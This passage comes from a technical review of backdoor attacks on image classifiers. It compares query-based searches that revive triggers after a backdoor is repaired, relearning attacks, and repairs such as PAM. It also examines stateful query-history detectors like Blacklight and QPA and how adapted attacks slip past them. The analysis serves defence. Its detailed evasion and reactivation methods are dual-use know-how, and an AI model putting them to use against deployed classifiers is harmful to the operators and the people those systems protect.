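The search also depends on access to the classifier's scores. With labels alone, an attacker could count how many pictures in the sample get the target label and keep any alteration that raises the count. This might work if the old trigger still succeeds on a few pictures, but if the count stays at zero, the attacker cannot tell which alterations help.

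### How well the search worked

The main test covered seven backdoor attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10. The attacks included a patch, a blended pattern and Nguyen and Tran's triggers, which vary with the picture. Each repair used clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training data. Three of the repairs were FT-SAM, which retrains the model so that small shifts in its weights matter less; SAU, which uses a form of training on adversarial examples; and FST, which resets the final layer during retraining.

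The table gives average attack success rates over the seven attacks.

| Repair | Old trigger | Search using scores | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 54.0% | 97.2% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 60.3% | 84.8% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 75.1% | 96.0% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 43.2% | 91.5% |
| FST | 2.4% | 55.3% | 96.5% |

In 6 of the 42 combinations of attack and repair, the trigger found using scores did worse than the old one. On models repaired with NAD, the search lowered the success rate of a smooth, low-frequency pattern from 75% to 17%, and that of a blended pattern from 48% to 14%. The search may have started from a poor position, because it changes the trigger before testing anything. An attacker could avoid the loss by going back to the old trigger.

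Triggers that differ from picture to picture gave mixed results. After FT-SAM, Nguyen and Tran's attack worked only 1% of the time, but this rose to 80% once the search had found a change to add to each picture's own trigger. After i-BAU, the attack worked only 20% of the time even with the search, and at most 22% of the time when the attacker had the model's weights. How hard a repair is to undo can therefore depend on the kind of trigger.

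Whether the search is worth the queries also depends on how many pictures the attacker can use. After FT-SAM, the old blended trigger still worked on 12.2% of pictures, so an attacker who tried it on a new, randomly chosen picture each time would have even odds of success within six attempts. The old patch trigger still worked on 1.6%, so even odds would take 43 attempts. An attacker who needs only one success, on any picture, could therefore reuse the old trigger and make far fewer queries than in a search lasting thousands of rounds.

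The search is more useful when the old trigger almost never works. After FST, the blended trigger succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so an attacker would need to submit 347 pictures for an even chance of getting at least one accepted. The trigger found by the search worked 83% of the time. The search may also be the better choice for an attacker who can submit only one picture or wants to get many accepted.

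Each of these triggers changes pixels slightly across the whole picture, so it suits a service that accepts uploaded files. An attacker at a camera could do much less with it, because nobody could reliably add it to a live view of their own face.

### The same search on models without a backdoor

Zhu and colleagues also ran the search on clean models to see whether it really revives a backdoor. The results cover ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks and three datasets.

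| Network and pictures | Clean model, scores | Repaired models, scores | Clean model, weights | Repaired models, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 57.0% | 59.9% | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 14.0% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 50.9% | 61.8% | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 51.0% | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | 41.4% | 53.4% | 61.7% | 79.3% |

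On average, the score-based search succeeded on 41% of inputs to clean models and 53% of inputs to repaired ones. Clean models have no backdoor to revive, so the 41% must come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, which probably also explains much of the success on repaired models.

The comparison is even less favourable in the setting that produced the main results, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the gap is only three percentage points. Part of that gap comes from failed repairs. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven old triggers working at least 97% of the time, and the average for repaired models includes these cases. The other five repairs average 57.6%, practically the same as the 57.0% for a clean model.

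Individual repairs differ more. The search reached 75% on FT-SAM's models, better than on a clean model, which is consistent with a surviving backdoor. It did worse on SAU's models, at 43%, perhaps because SAU resembles adversarial training and so makes the model harder to fool in general.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that repaired models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. The strongest support comes from Tiny ImageNet, with 41% for repaired models against 14% for clean ones, though the 41% average may include failed repairs. In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, they add that the new triggers activate the network in much the same way as the old ones, and differently from a universal adversarial perturbation made from scratch. They also found that starting from the old trigger was easier and faster, and produced a trigger that withstood random noise better. A dormant backdoor therefore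 probably helps the search, but on CIFAR-10 it seems to make little difference to how often an attacker with query access succeeds.

An attacker has no reason to care which weakness a new trigger exploits, but the operator does, because even a perfect repair of the backdoor would only make the classifier as safe as a clean one. On CIFAR-10, the search for a trigger would still succeed more than half the time.

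### Adding noise to each query

A defender can try to disrupt a guided search by adding random noise to every query, so that the attacker can't easily tell whether an alteration helped. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four repairs with noise of up to 0.05, which was also the limit on the attacker's change.

With the lightest noise, 0.01, ordinary accuracy was 89–92% and the attack succeeded 72–91% of the time. With the heaviest noise, accuracy fell to 67–70%, but the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time. More noise didn't always make the attack less successful. On the model repaired with SAU, its success rate rose from 72% to 84% when the noise increased from 0.01 to 0.02.

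Zhu and colleagues' figures suggest that their attack can succeed under heavy noise, since the trigger still works more than half the time, which is very useful to an attacker. They nevertheless describe these attacks as having failed and list noisy queries as a limitation. That much noise also makes the service misclassify nearly a third of ordinary pictures, which would leave it with few customers. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that randomness hinders query-based searches. This test shows some effect of that kind, but too little to protect the operator without an intolerable loss of accuracy.

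### Practising on imitation repairs

A supplier who kept the backdoored model can do much of the search for a working trigger in private. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by repairing copies of their model with three different methods, computing one input change that worked on all three copies, and using it against models repaired by three other methods. An attacker can find the trigger this way without querying the deployed classifier.

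In the May 2024 preprint, this approach succeeded 81% of the time against SAU and 70% against FST. Both rates are higher than those for the score-based search, but the comparison isn't exact because the attacker had more sample pictures and a different limit on the size of the change. The preprint's transfer results for FT-SAM are identical to the results of a different experiment on i-BAU, which appears to be an error. The remaining transfer figures may be right, but they need confirmation.

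Zhu and colleagues tried the same approach on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. After a repair called CleanCLIP, old triggers worked 27% of the time on average, and triggers computed on a substitute model worked 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the triggers transferred so well because the two repairs in this test are similar.

If these transfer rates hold up, a supplier would do better to search for a trigger on a private model than on the deployed classifier. The operator would then see a few attempts with a trigger that had already worked on another model, instead of thousands of failed attempts. But the transfer experiments didn't include a clean model for comparison, so they don't show how much of the success comes from the backdoor.

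### Relearning a backdoor from a few pictures

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found clearer evidence that part of a backdoor survives repair. They retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five passes through 1,000 pictures, of which one to ten carried the old trigger and the target label and the rest were clean.

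Training on five such pictures raised a patch trigger's success rate from less than 5% to 100% in all five repaired models. Training on a single picture restored a blended trigger's success rate to between 55% and 100%. In clean models that received the same training, the patch worked only 0.2% of the time and the blended trigger 8.1%. Min and colleagues limited the number of pictures because ten pictures with the patch would have planted a backdoor even in a clean model.

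Unlike the control in the query experiments, this one leaves little doubt that the repaired models kept a trace of their backdoors. However, the attacker has to change the model's weights, which nobody can do just by submitting pictures at a door. An attacker might be able to change them if the company kept training the classifier on submitted pictures and let the attacker influence their labels.

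### How much access the "query-based" attack needs

Min and colleagues then tried to turn relearning into an attack on a model whose weights stay fixed. They trained a small network to look at a picture and produce a slight change to it, of at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. When the attacker adds this change to a triggered picture, the repaired model should answer as though it had relearned the backdoor. Their method has three steps:

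1. They retrain a copy of the repaired model on a few triggered pictures, as in the previous experiment.
2. They train the generator so that the repaired model's output on a changed picture matches the retrained copy's output on the unchanged one.
3. They add a penalty if the changed picture also fools a second model, which they have repaired using the real trigger with correct labels.

Min and colleagues added the penalty because the first version of the generator also fooled clean models. They suspect that it was producing ordinary adversarial examples, which fits the result of Zhu and colleagues' control. With the penalty, success rates rose by an average of 66 percentage points on repaired models and stayed low on clean models. The generator also had little effect on pictures without the original trigger.

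They call this a query-based attack and describe it as using "only model querying". That is true of the final step, when the attacker submits a changed picture, but building the generator takes much more access. The attacker needs the repaired model's weights to retrain a copy of it, and the usual way of training the generator also requires them, to calculate how each change affects the output. The outsider at the office door doesn't have those weights.

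A more realistic attacker knows the original backdoored model but not how the company repaired it. Min and colleagues tested a similar case by training the generator against one repair and trying it on models repaired in other ways. The average success rate was 32%. At that rate, an attacker who used a different picture each time would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

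As with Nguyen and Tran's triggers, retrying with the same picture wouldn't help. The generator also doesn't learn from failed attempts. All the searching happens before the first query, so a live attack with the generator is neither blind redrawing nor guided search.

### Repairs meant to last

Min and colleagues also asked why relearning was so fast. They mixed the weights of a backdoored model and its repaired version in different proportions and tested each mixture. For most repairs, the old trigger worked more than 20% of the time once the backdoored model supplied over half of the mixture. For models repaired with the real trigger, the success rate stayed very low until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%.

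They conclude that most repairs stop too early, while the model is still close to its backdoored state. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes it further away. The defender first reconstructs approximate triggers with an existing tool, then repeats these steps:

1. From the current weights *W*, take a step of size ρ back towards the backdoored weights *W*₀.
2. At that point, calculate the adjustment that would improve the answers on clean pictures and on pictures with reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels.
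3. Apply the adjustment to *W* itself.

The intermediate point is

*W* + ρ(*W*₀ − *W*) / ‖*W*₀ − *W*‖.

A model at this point usually has a stronger backdoor than the current model does, so the defender still has backdoor behavior to correct after the current model appears clean.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% of the training data poisoned, relearning raised the average success rate to only 4.5% in models repaired with PAM. The repair lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate after relearning was 7.5%, and the repair lowered accuracy by about five points.

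The attack's success rate after relearning depends heavily on the step size. In a test with the blended trigger, relearning restored the rate to 33% at the smallest step but to only 0.3% at the largest. Min and colleagues used different steps for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a company would not normally know which attack it faced. The researchers suggest choosing a step that keeps ordinary accuracy above a fixed level, which a defender can check without knowing the trigger.

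PAM was tested against relearning, so it isn't clear how well it would work against an attacker who searches for triggers by querying the model. It might remove any advantage the dormant backdoor gives the attacker, but it has no obvious way to remove the weakness that clean models also have.

Stronger backdoor removal doesn't necessarily prevent reactivation. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the backdoor from the rest of the network. The method learns a mask that prunes the parts responsible for the backdoor, and an inverse mask that keeps those parts and prunes the ones needed for ordinary pictures. It uses the model under the inverse mask to help construct likely triggers, then adjusts the main mask until those triggers stop working.

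In tests on four kinds of convolutional network, each repaired using 100 clean pictures per class, the median success rate of the old triggers fell to 4.2%. But Dunnett and colleagues state that the method "does not improve robustness against backdoor reactivation attacks". A low success rate for the old trigger is evidently weak evidence of how the model will respond to an altered one.

They also tried the method on vision transformers trained to recognise traffic signs. It worked well against a patch, but Nguyen and Tran's triggers still succeeded 67% to 73% of the time. An attacker using those triggers could keep the generator from before the repair and would not need to search for new ones.

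### Triggers that work without any search

Blind redrawing can succeed only if the classifier already responds to triggers that the attacker hasn't tested on it. Salem and colleagues trained their classifiers to do this. A model that the attacker trained on just one trigger may also respond to new ones.

Feng and colleagues' Lilith attack shows that planting one trigger in a classifier can make other triggers work too. This could give an attacker new triggers after the operator has blocked the first. The attacker chooses the new triggers with a stand-in model, so the result does not show that a random pattern is likely to work.

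People other than the attacker who planted the backdoor may also be able to find new working triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, constructed working triggers without the original trigger or the training data. They first made a smoothed version of the poisoned classifier and computed adversarial examples for it. Those examples tended to show colours or shapes related to the backdoor, which a person could cut out and use as new triggers. The method requires access to the classifier and a person to choose the useful parts, so it is closer to guided search than to drawing patterns at random.

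A guided search may find a working trigger even when random triggers rarely succeed, as Jindal and colleagues' attempt to make a backdoor narrower illustrates.

A researcher could run a simple baseline on repaired models by adding random changes to the old trigger, within the same size limit and for the same number of queries as Zhu and colleagues' search, but ignoring the returned scores. The difference between the two success rates would show how much the scores help the search. Zhu and colleagues' main results compare the search with the unaltered old trigger, so they don't isolate this effect.

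An attacker could also combine the approaches by adjusting the random numbers given to Salem and colleagues' generator after each failure, rather than replacing them, and keeping the adjustments that raise the classifier's confidence in "Alice". This might take far fewer queries than altering the picture square by square, because there are fewer numbers to adjust and the generator already produces patterns that the original model accepted. It could also fail completely on a repaired model if the repair has removed the model's response to everything the generator can make.

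## Experiments on recognising an attacker from past queries

An attacker has to send a new query for each trigger they try, and an operator can record those queries. Apart from TRIM, which stores the regions it has checked, the detectors described so far assess each picture separately. A query-history detector compares each query with earlier ones to recognise an attack in progress. Researchers developed these detectors to stop people finding adversarial examples, which usually requires submitting hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Someone who tried many triggers on the same photograph would also submit many similar pictures.

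### What the detector stores and compares

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts these detectors share. A feature extractor turns each query into a short description, which should change little when the picture changes little. A store holds the descriptions of past queries, and a similarity procedure measures how close the new description is to them. If the new description is too close, the detector takes an action such as rejecting the query or closing the account that sent it.

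Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a separate query history for each account. Their feature extractor, a neural network, turns each picture into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers for a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and very different numbers for unrelated pictures. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest entries in the account's history and averages their distances from the query. If the average is below a threshold, the operator clears the history and can close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

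In tests against the detector, two attacks that use only the classifier's labels always succeeded in the end, but they triggered many detections, and the attacker would lose an account with each one. The NES attack took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector can't flag queries more often than that, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison.

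An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries. Chen and colleagues tried simple changes, such as altering the brightness, and also trained a network to change pictures as much as possible without affecting the classifier's answer. With that network, the NES attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly caught the same attack only 12 times, so the first detector's trained feature extractor made a large difference.

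Storage is not a serious obstacle. Chen and colleagues calculate that an account sending 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would take up about 5.5 GB.

### From separate accounts to a shared history

Keeping a separate history for each account protects the operator only if accounts are hard to get. An attacker with enough accounts could send 50 similar pictures from each without being detected. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore assume that the attacker controls many accounts and internet addresses, and moves to another whenever the operator blocks one. Their system, also called Blacklight, keeps a single history for all users. It rejects suspicious queries without closing accounts, so a false alarm denies an honest user only one answer.

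A shared history can contain millions of pictures, and comparing them directly would take too long. With pictures of ImageNet size, one comparison against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which it makes as follows:

1. It rounds each pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, out of a range of 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the rows of the picture end to end and slides a window along them, one value at a time. For CIFAR-10, the window is 20 values long.
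3. It applies a one-way hash function to the contents of each window, together with a secret random value. The result is a number that reveals nothing useful about the contents.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and 3,053 windows. A small local change affects only the windows that overlap it, so most of the hashes stay the same. Without the secret value, the attacker can't work out which windows the fingerprint contains.

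Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%, and a million fingerprints took up about 2 GB.

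The share of attack queries that Blacklight flags matters more than how soon it first detects the attack, because a persistent attacker keeps querying after a rejection. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of queries from every attack except Boundary, where it flagged 62% to 95%. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who kept querying after a rejection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

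This comparison is rather unfair to the older system, which clears its history after each detection and so can't flag more than one query in 51, or just under 2%. Chen and colleagues relied on the loss of an account to stop the attacker, while Li, Shan and colleagues assume that losing one makes little difference. The better design depends on how easily an attacker can replace an account.

### What a rejection gives away

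The attacker learns from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and from an ordinary answer that it was different enough. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this to develop a general method for adapting existing attacks. The attacker uses early queries to estimate how different the pictures need to be, keeps later ones about that far apart, and generates a replacement whenever the detector rejects one.

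They adapted six attacks in this way and allowed each up to 100,000 queries. The table shows the results against Blacklight. The ranges cover the six attacks, and the query counts are averages over successful attempts.

| Pictures | Success of ordinary attacks | Success of adapted attacks | Queries needed by adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% | 145–3,302 |
| ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% | 173–37,924 |
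| Faces of 307 people | 0% | 73–100% | 167–31,512 |

The face recognition test most closely resembles the office door example. Some attacks only had to make the classifier name the wrong person, but others had to make it name a particular person, as someone posing as Alice would. One of these targeted attacks used the classifier's scores and always succeeded, taking 7,719 queries on average. Another used only labels and succeeded 93% of the time, with an average of 8,931 queries.

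Blacklight still made some attacks slower. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries against an unprotected classifier and 1,540 against a protected one. This slowdown is modest compared with the complete protection that the original tests suggested.

Chen and colleagues' detector did no better. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found that the ordinary attacks worked at least 98% of the time if the attacker had between 2 and 21 accounts. The 2019 tests had produced much higher account counts, partly because the attacks took more queries. The 2023 version of NES also used the classifier's scores, whereas the earlier version used only its labels.

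An operator could respond by also flagging pictures that are less alike. When Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's threshold to do this, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, another fingerprinting system.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Let *H*(*x*) be the description of a picture *x*, δ the change an attacker makes to it, and τ the largest distance at which the detector treats two descriptions as similar. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two ordinary pictures, then

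detection rate = *P*(‖*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* + δ)‖ ≤ τ),

false positive rate = *P*(‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ τ).

Raising τ can only increase both probabilities. A larger δ tends to reduce the detection rate without affecting the false positive rate, so the operator has to accept more false alarms to catch the same share of attacks.

Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false positive rate, but it is too loose to help much in choosing a threshold. The false positive rate enters the general formula only through the factor 1/(1 − false positive rate), which changes by about 1% as the rate rises from zero to 1%. Their measurements are more informative, showing that with Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and that larger changes between queries made the trade-off worse.

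Larger changes also hinder an attacker looking for an adversarial example. Many attacks estimate how to alter the next picture by comparing the classifier's answers to nearby ones, and Hooda and colleagues found that these estimates became less useful as the pictures moved further apart. A backdoor attacker who redraws triggers blindly doesn't need such estimates, so they can make successive pictures as different as they like, provided that the trigger still works.

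### Looking at a whole run of queries

An attacker may keep every pair of queries just far enough apart to pass a pairwise similarity check and still leave a long chain of related images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes QPA, a detector that looks for these chains. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two have almost nothing in common. Ordinary queries mostly remain separate or form small groups, while an attack produces a large connected group.

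QPA scores a group by adding up the similarities along its links, so a long chain of weak resemblances can score highly even if no single pair looks suspicious. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network uses their structure to remove false alarms.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA against the adapted attacks from 2023. The attacks had an average success rate of 4.08% against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The attacks could respond to QPA's rejections, but their method was designed for detectors that compare pairs of queries. An attack designed to break up the chains might do better.

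The highest success rates against QPA were 20% and 18%, for two attacks on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finished within ten queries, which makes them hard to detect. QPA examines only groups of more than 15 pictures. It needed about 20 queries on average to detect an ordinary attack, while Blacklight needed about five.

QPA's lower false-alarm rate may matter more for a camera at a door. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted harmless frames from videos of people's faces, Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. A camera that takes several pictures of each visitor would produce similar near-duplicates, so an operator who used Blacklight would at least have to treat each visitor's pictures as a single query.

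*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) deals with near-duplicates by also checking the classifier's answers. Its detector has two stages. The first makes fingerprints much as Blacklight does, but it also shifts the pixel values by a secret amount and sometimes rounds them up at random. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error how large a change will prevent a match. The threshold is deliberately loose, so this stage also collects many harmless pictures.

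The second stage looks at groups of at least 15 similar pictures. It takes the label that the classifier gave the first picture and follows the classifier's confidence in that label through the rest. An attacker who uses each answer to design the next query produces confidences that depend on one another, whereas the confidences for frames from a security camera should vary independently. The detector checks this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time. Its statistic is

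*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σₖ ρₖ² / (*n* − *k*),

where *n* is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between confidences *k* queries apart, and the sum covers several values of *k*. If *Q* is larger than chance would explain, the detector reports an attack. The operator can run the test even if users see only labels, because the classifier calculates the confidences anyway.

On a mixture of attack queries, ordinary pictures and camera stills, the results were as follows. The rates are averages over five attacks.

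| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-stage detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.42 is far above the 0.1% in its original tests, mainly because 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless pictures were camera stills. Tuning removed the false positives, but Blacklight then missed nearly half of the attack queries on ImageNet. The two-stage detector largely avoids this trade-off because it has a second source of evidence.

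Its resistance to adapted attacks is less certain. Lee, Fang and Chang tried adapted versions of two attacks against the first stage alone, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But both also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng, Fawaz and colleagues had reported that the same two attacks succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. The newer test may therefore have used weaker versions of the attacks, or a setting that was harder for the attacker.

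Query histories can also help outside image classification. In *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023), the classifier decides whether a program is malicious based on which features it has, such as calls to particular system functions. An attacker can't change these features slightly and has to add or replace whole ones without breaking the program. Similarity measures designed for images therefore work poorly. MalProtect combines several signs of an attack, including how far apart the queries are and which features they share, and uses another model to weigh them. Rashid and Such report that it reduced successful evasion by more than 80% for both Android and Windows malware.

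### A new trigger on the same photograph

None of the studies described here tested a query-history detector on an attacker who retries backdoor triggers. How well these detectors would work against such an attacker can only be inferred from their designs and from the tests on adversarial examples.

Fingerprints should work well if the attacker uploads the same photograph each time and changes only a small patch. A 5 × 5 pixel square on a CIFAR-10 picture overlaps about 170 of Blacklight's 3,053 windows, so two attempts with different squares in different places would differ in about 340 windows, or 11%. Their fingerprints should still share more than 40 of their 50 hashes, well above the threshold of 25. Each square would have to cover about a sixth of the picture before half the windows differed.

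Blacklight would thus reject most attempts after the first, and the attacker would not find out whether those triggers worked. If it rejects a share *c* of repeated attempts regardless of the trigger, the pass rate falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *c*). A rejection rate of 98%, which is typical of Blacklight's original results, would reduce a pass rate of 1% to 0.02%. If attempts were independent, the attacker would then need nearly 3,500 of them for an even chance of success, up from 69.

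A generated pattern that covers the whole picture could be harder to match. Changing a single rounded value in a window completely changes that window's hash, so such a pattern might leave few hashes intact. Some evidence suggests that matches can survive, though. Lee, Fang and Chang made sequences of 50 copies of one picture, with different random noise added to each copy. Blacklight flagged 97 of 100 such sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 of 100 on ImageNet.

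The same experiment suggests that the two-stage detector would miss an attacker who redraws triggers blindly. Lee, Fang and Chang counted the noisy copies as harmless, and their system flagged none of those sequences on either dataset. The second stage should treat blindly drawn triggers like the noise, since each is independent of the earlier answers. The classifier's confidence might jump from one attempt to the next, but the jumps would follow no pattern over time. At the threshold Lee, Fang and Chang chose, the correlation test wrongly flagged about 2% of unrelated sequences, and it should flag blind retries about as rarely.

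The first stage would probably detect the similar photographs, but the second would classify them as harmless. An operator worried about backdoors might therefore prefer to reject similar pictures without checking for correlation, even though this would inconvenience honest users who submit the same photograph twice. QPA might also do better, because it uses the similarity of the pictures and the links between them, not the correlation between answers. But its neural network was trained to recognise the branching structure of searches for adversarial examples, and a group of blind retries might have a different structure.

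Guided search should be easier to recognise. Zhu and colleagues based their search on Square Attack, and the two-stage detector caught the ordinary form of that attack every time.

### A new photograph each time

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence only stops attacks that stay close to one picture. An attacker who would accept any misclassified picture could submit unrelated ones, and should need about 13 attempts if the classifier is right 92% of the time. Similarly, if any accepted picture will do, a backdoor attacker can put each new trigger on a new photograph.

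Even a fixed trigger would be hard for Blacklight to detect in this case. A square five pixels wide contributes 15 consecutive colour values from each row, but the window is 20 values long, so every window that touches the square also contains some of the surrounding photograph. Two different photographs with the same square would therefore normally share no more hashes than they would without it. TRIM's memory would be more likely to detect the trigger, because it compares separate regions.

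The table sets out what each kind of record would probably pick up. All of the entries are inferences.

| What changes between attempts | Whole-picture fingerprints | Test for correlated answers | Memory of trigger regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger, at random | Match | No correlation | No match |
| The trigger, guided by earlier scores | Match | Correlation | Match if the triggers stay similar |
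| The photograph | No match | Too few similar pictures to test | Match |
| Both, at random | No match | Too few similar pictures to test | No match |

The last row is the most favourable to the attacker, and backdoors with picture-specific triggers, such as Nguyen and Tran's, lead to it automatically.

At the office door, the attacker can change the lighting, the background and the angle, but the photographs still have to show the same person. The company could therefore store the face templates of people the lock has refused and look for a stranger who keeps coming back. It would need a separate face-recognition model, because a trigger might distort the templates from the backdoored one. The attacker could still wear a disguise or send someone else, and an honest employee whom the lock often fails to recognise would look much like an attacker.

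### How many attempts come before the alarm

Query-history detectors can more easily catch an attack that takes thousands of queries. A backdoor attacker with a high pass rate may need only a few, and might finish before the detector has received enough similar pictures to act.

The next table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds before this happens, assuming that attempts are independent and that the detector stops everything once it can act.

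| Attempts before the detector can act | Pass rate 20% | Pass rate 5% | Pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Blacklight) | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 15 (QPA and the two-stage detector) | 96% | 54% | 14% |
| 50 (Chen and colleagues' detector, one account) | Over 99% | 92% | 39% |

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives the attacker more attempts. The delay does little harm if the classifier's other defences have reduced the pass rate to a small fraction of 1%. If those defences only meet the common standard of 20%, Blacklight is the only one of these systems that could act in time, and only if the attacker keeps using the same photograph.

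An attacker can also wait for the operator to clear the query history. Li, Shan and colleagues suggest clearing it about once a day, to limit storage and change the secret value. They tested an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes when the history is empty. On CIFAR-10, the fastest of their five attacks would have taken 1,092 days. Suppose instead that a backdoor attacker tries the same photograph once a day, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker would reach even odds of success in 69 days, or in four days if each attempt had a 20% chance.

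## What limits repeated queries in deployed services

Query-history detectors look for similarities between queries, but a service can also simply count each user's rejected queries and ban anyone who has too many. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, suggest that any security-critical system probably does this. For an attacker who expects many failures, this limit may matter more than the price of each query.

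### The cost of a rejected query

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Their example is someone who wants to post forbidden pictures on a social media site. The site lets users upload hundreds of harmless photographs, but every picture that its filter classes as forbidden brings the account closer to suspension. If *N* is the number of queries and *F* the number that the system flags, the attacker pays

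cost = *N* × *c*₀ + *F* × *c*₁.

The base cost *c*₀ includes bandwidth and service fees. The extra cost of a flagged query, *c*₁, is much larger because it includes the risk of losing the account.

One study ran several label-only attacks, which search for adversarial examples, on a standard ImageNet classifier. A query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

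| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 74% | 244 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

The figures are medians. RayS limits the largest change to any one pixel, while the other attacks limit the combined change across all pixels, so its figures are not strictly comparable with theirs.

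The high share of flagged queries comes partly from the way the attacks search. Most of them repeatedly draw a line between the forbidden picture and one that the classifier accepts, then look for the point where the classifier's answer changes. The quickest method is to keep halving the interval by testing its midpoint, which takes about ten queries on a line of 1,000 steps. The classifier flags about half of those queries.

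Debenedetti and colleagues start from the accepted end instead and move one small step at a time until the first rejection. This can take 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only one. A compromise is to take large steps until the first rejection, then go back and search the last large step in small ones. This takes at most about 63 queries in total, two of them flagged. With the small-step search and some early stopping, RayS made 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flagged queries, although it made more queries overall.

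They also tested a commercial filter for sexual images on 200 pictures. It returns a score from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as flagged. RayS needed 225 queries to get a typical picture past the filter, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The changes to the pictures were noticeable but left the content recognisable.

They used Meta's published rules to convert these figures into numbers of accounts. Under those rules, seven violations bring a one-day ban on posting and ten bring a 30-day ban. An attacker who abandons each account after seven violations would use up about 25 accounts with ordinary RayS and about 12 with the modified version. They estimate from such policies that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. This estimate is an educated guess, because platforms publish few details of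 their filters. The commercial filter they tested did not penalise flagged pictures.

### What trigger retries would cost

A backdoor attacker who redraws triggers blindly fails on every attempt except the last. If the attempts are independent, the pass rate is *q* and the system flags every failure, the expected cost is

*c*₀ / *q* + *c*₁ × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

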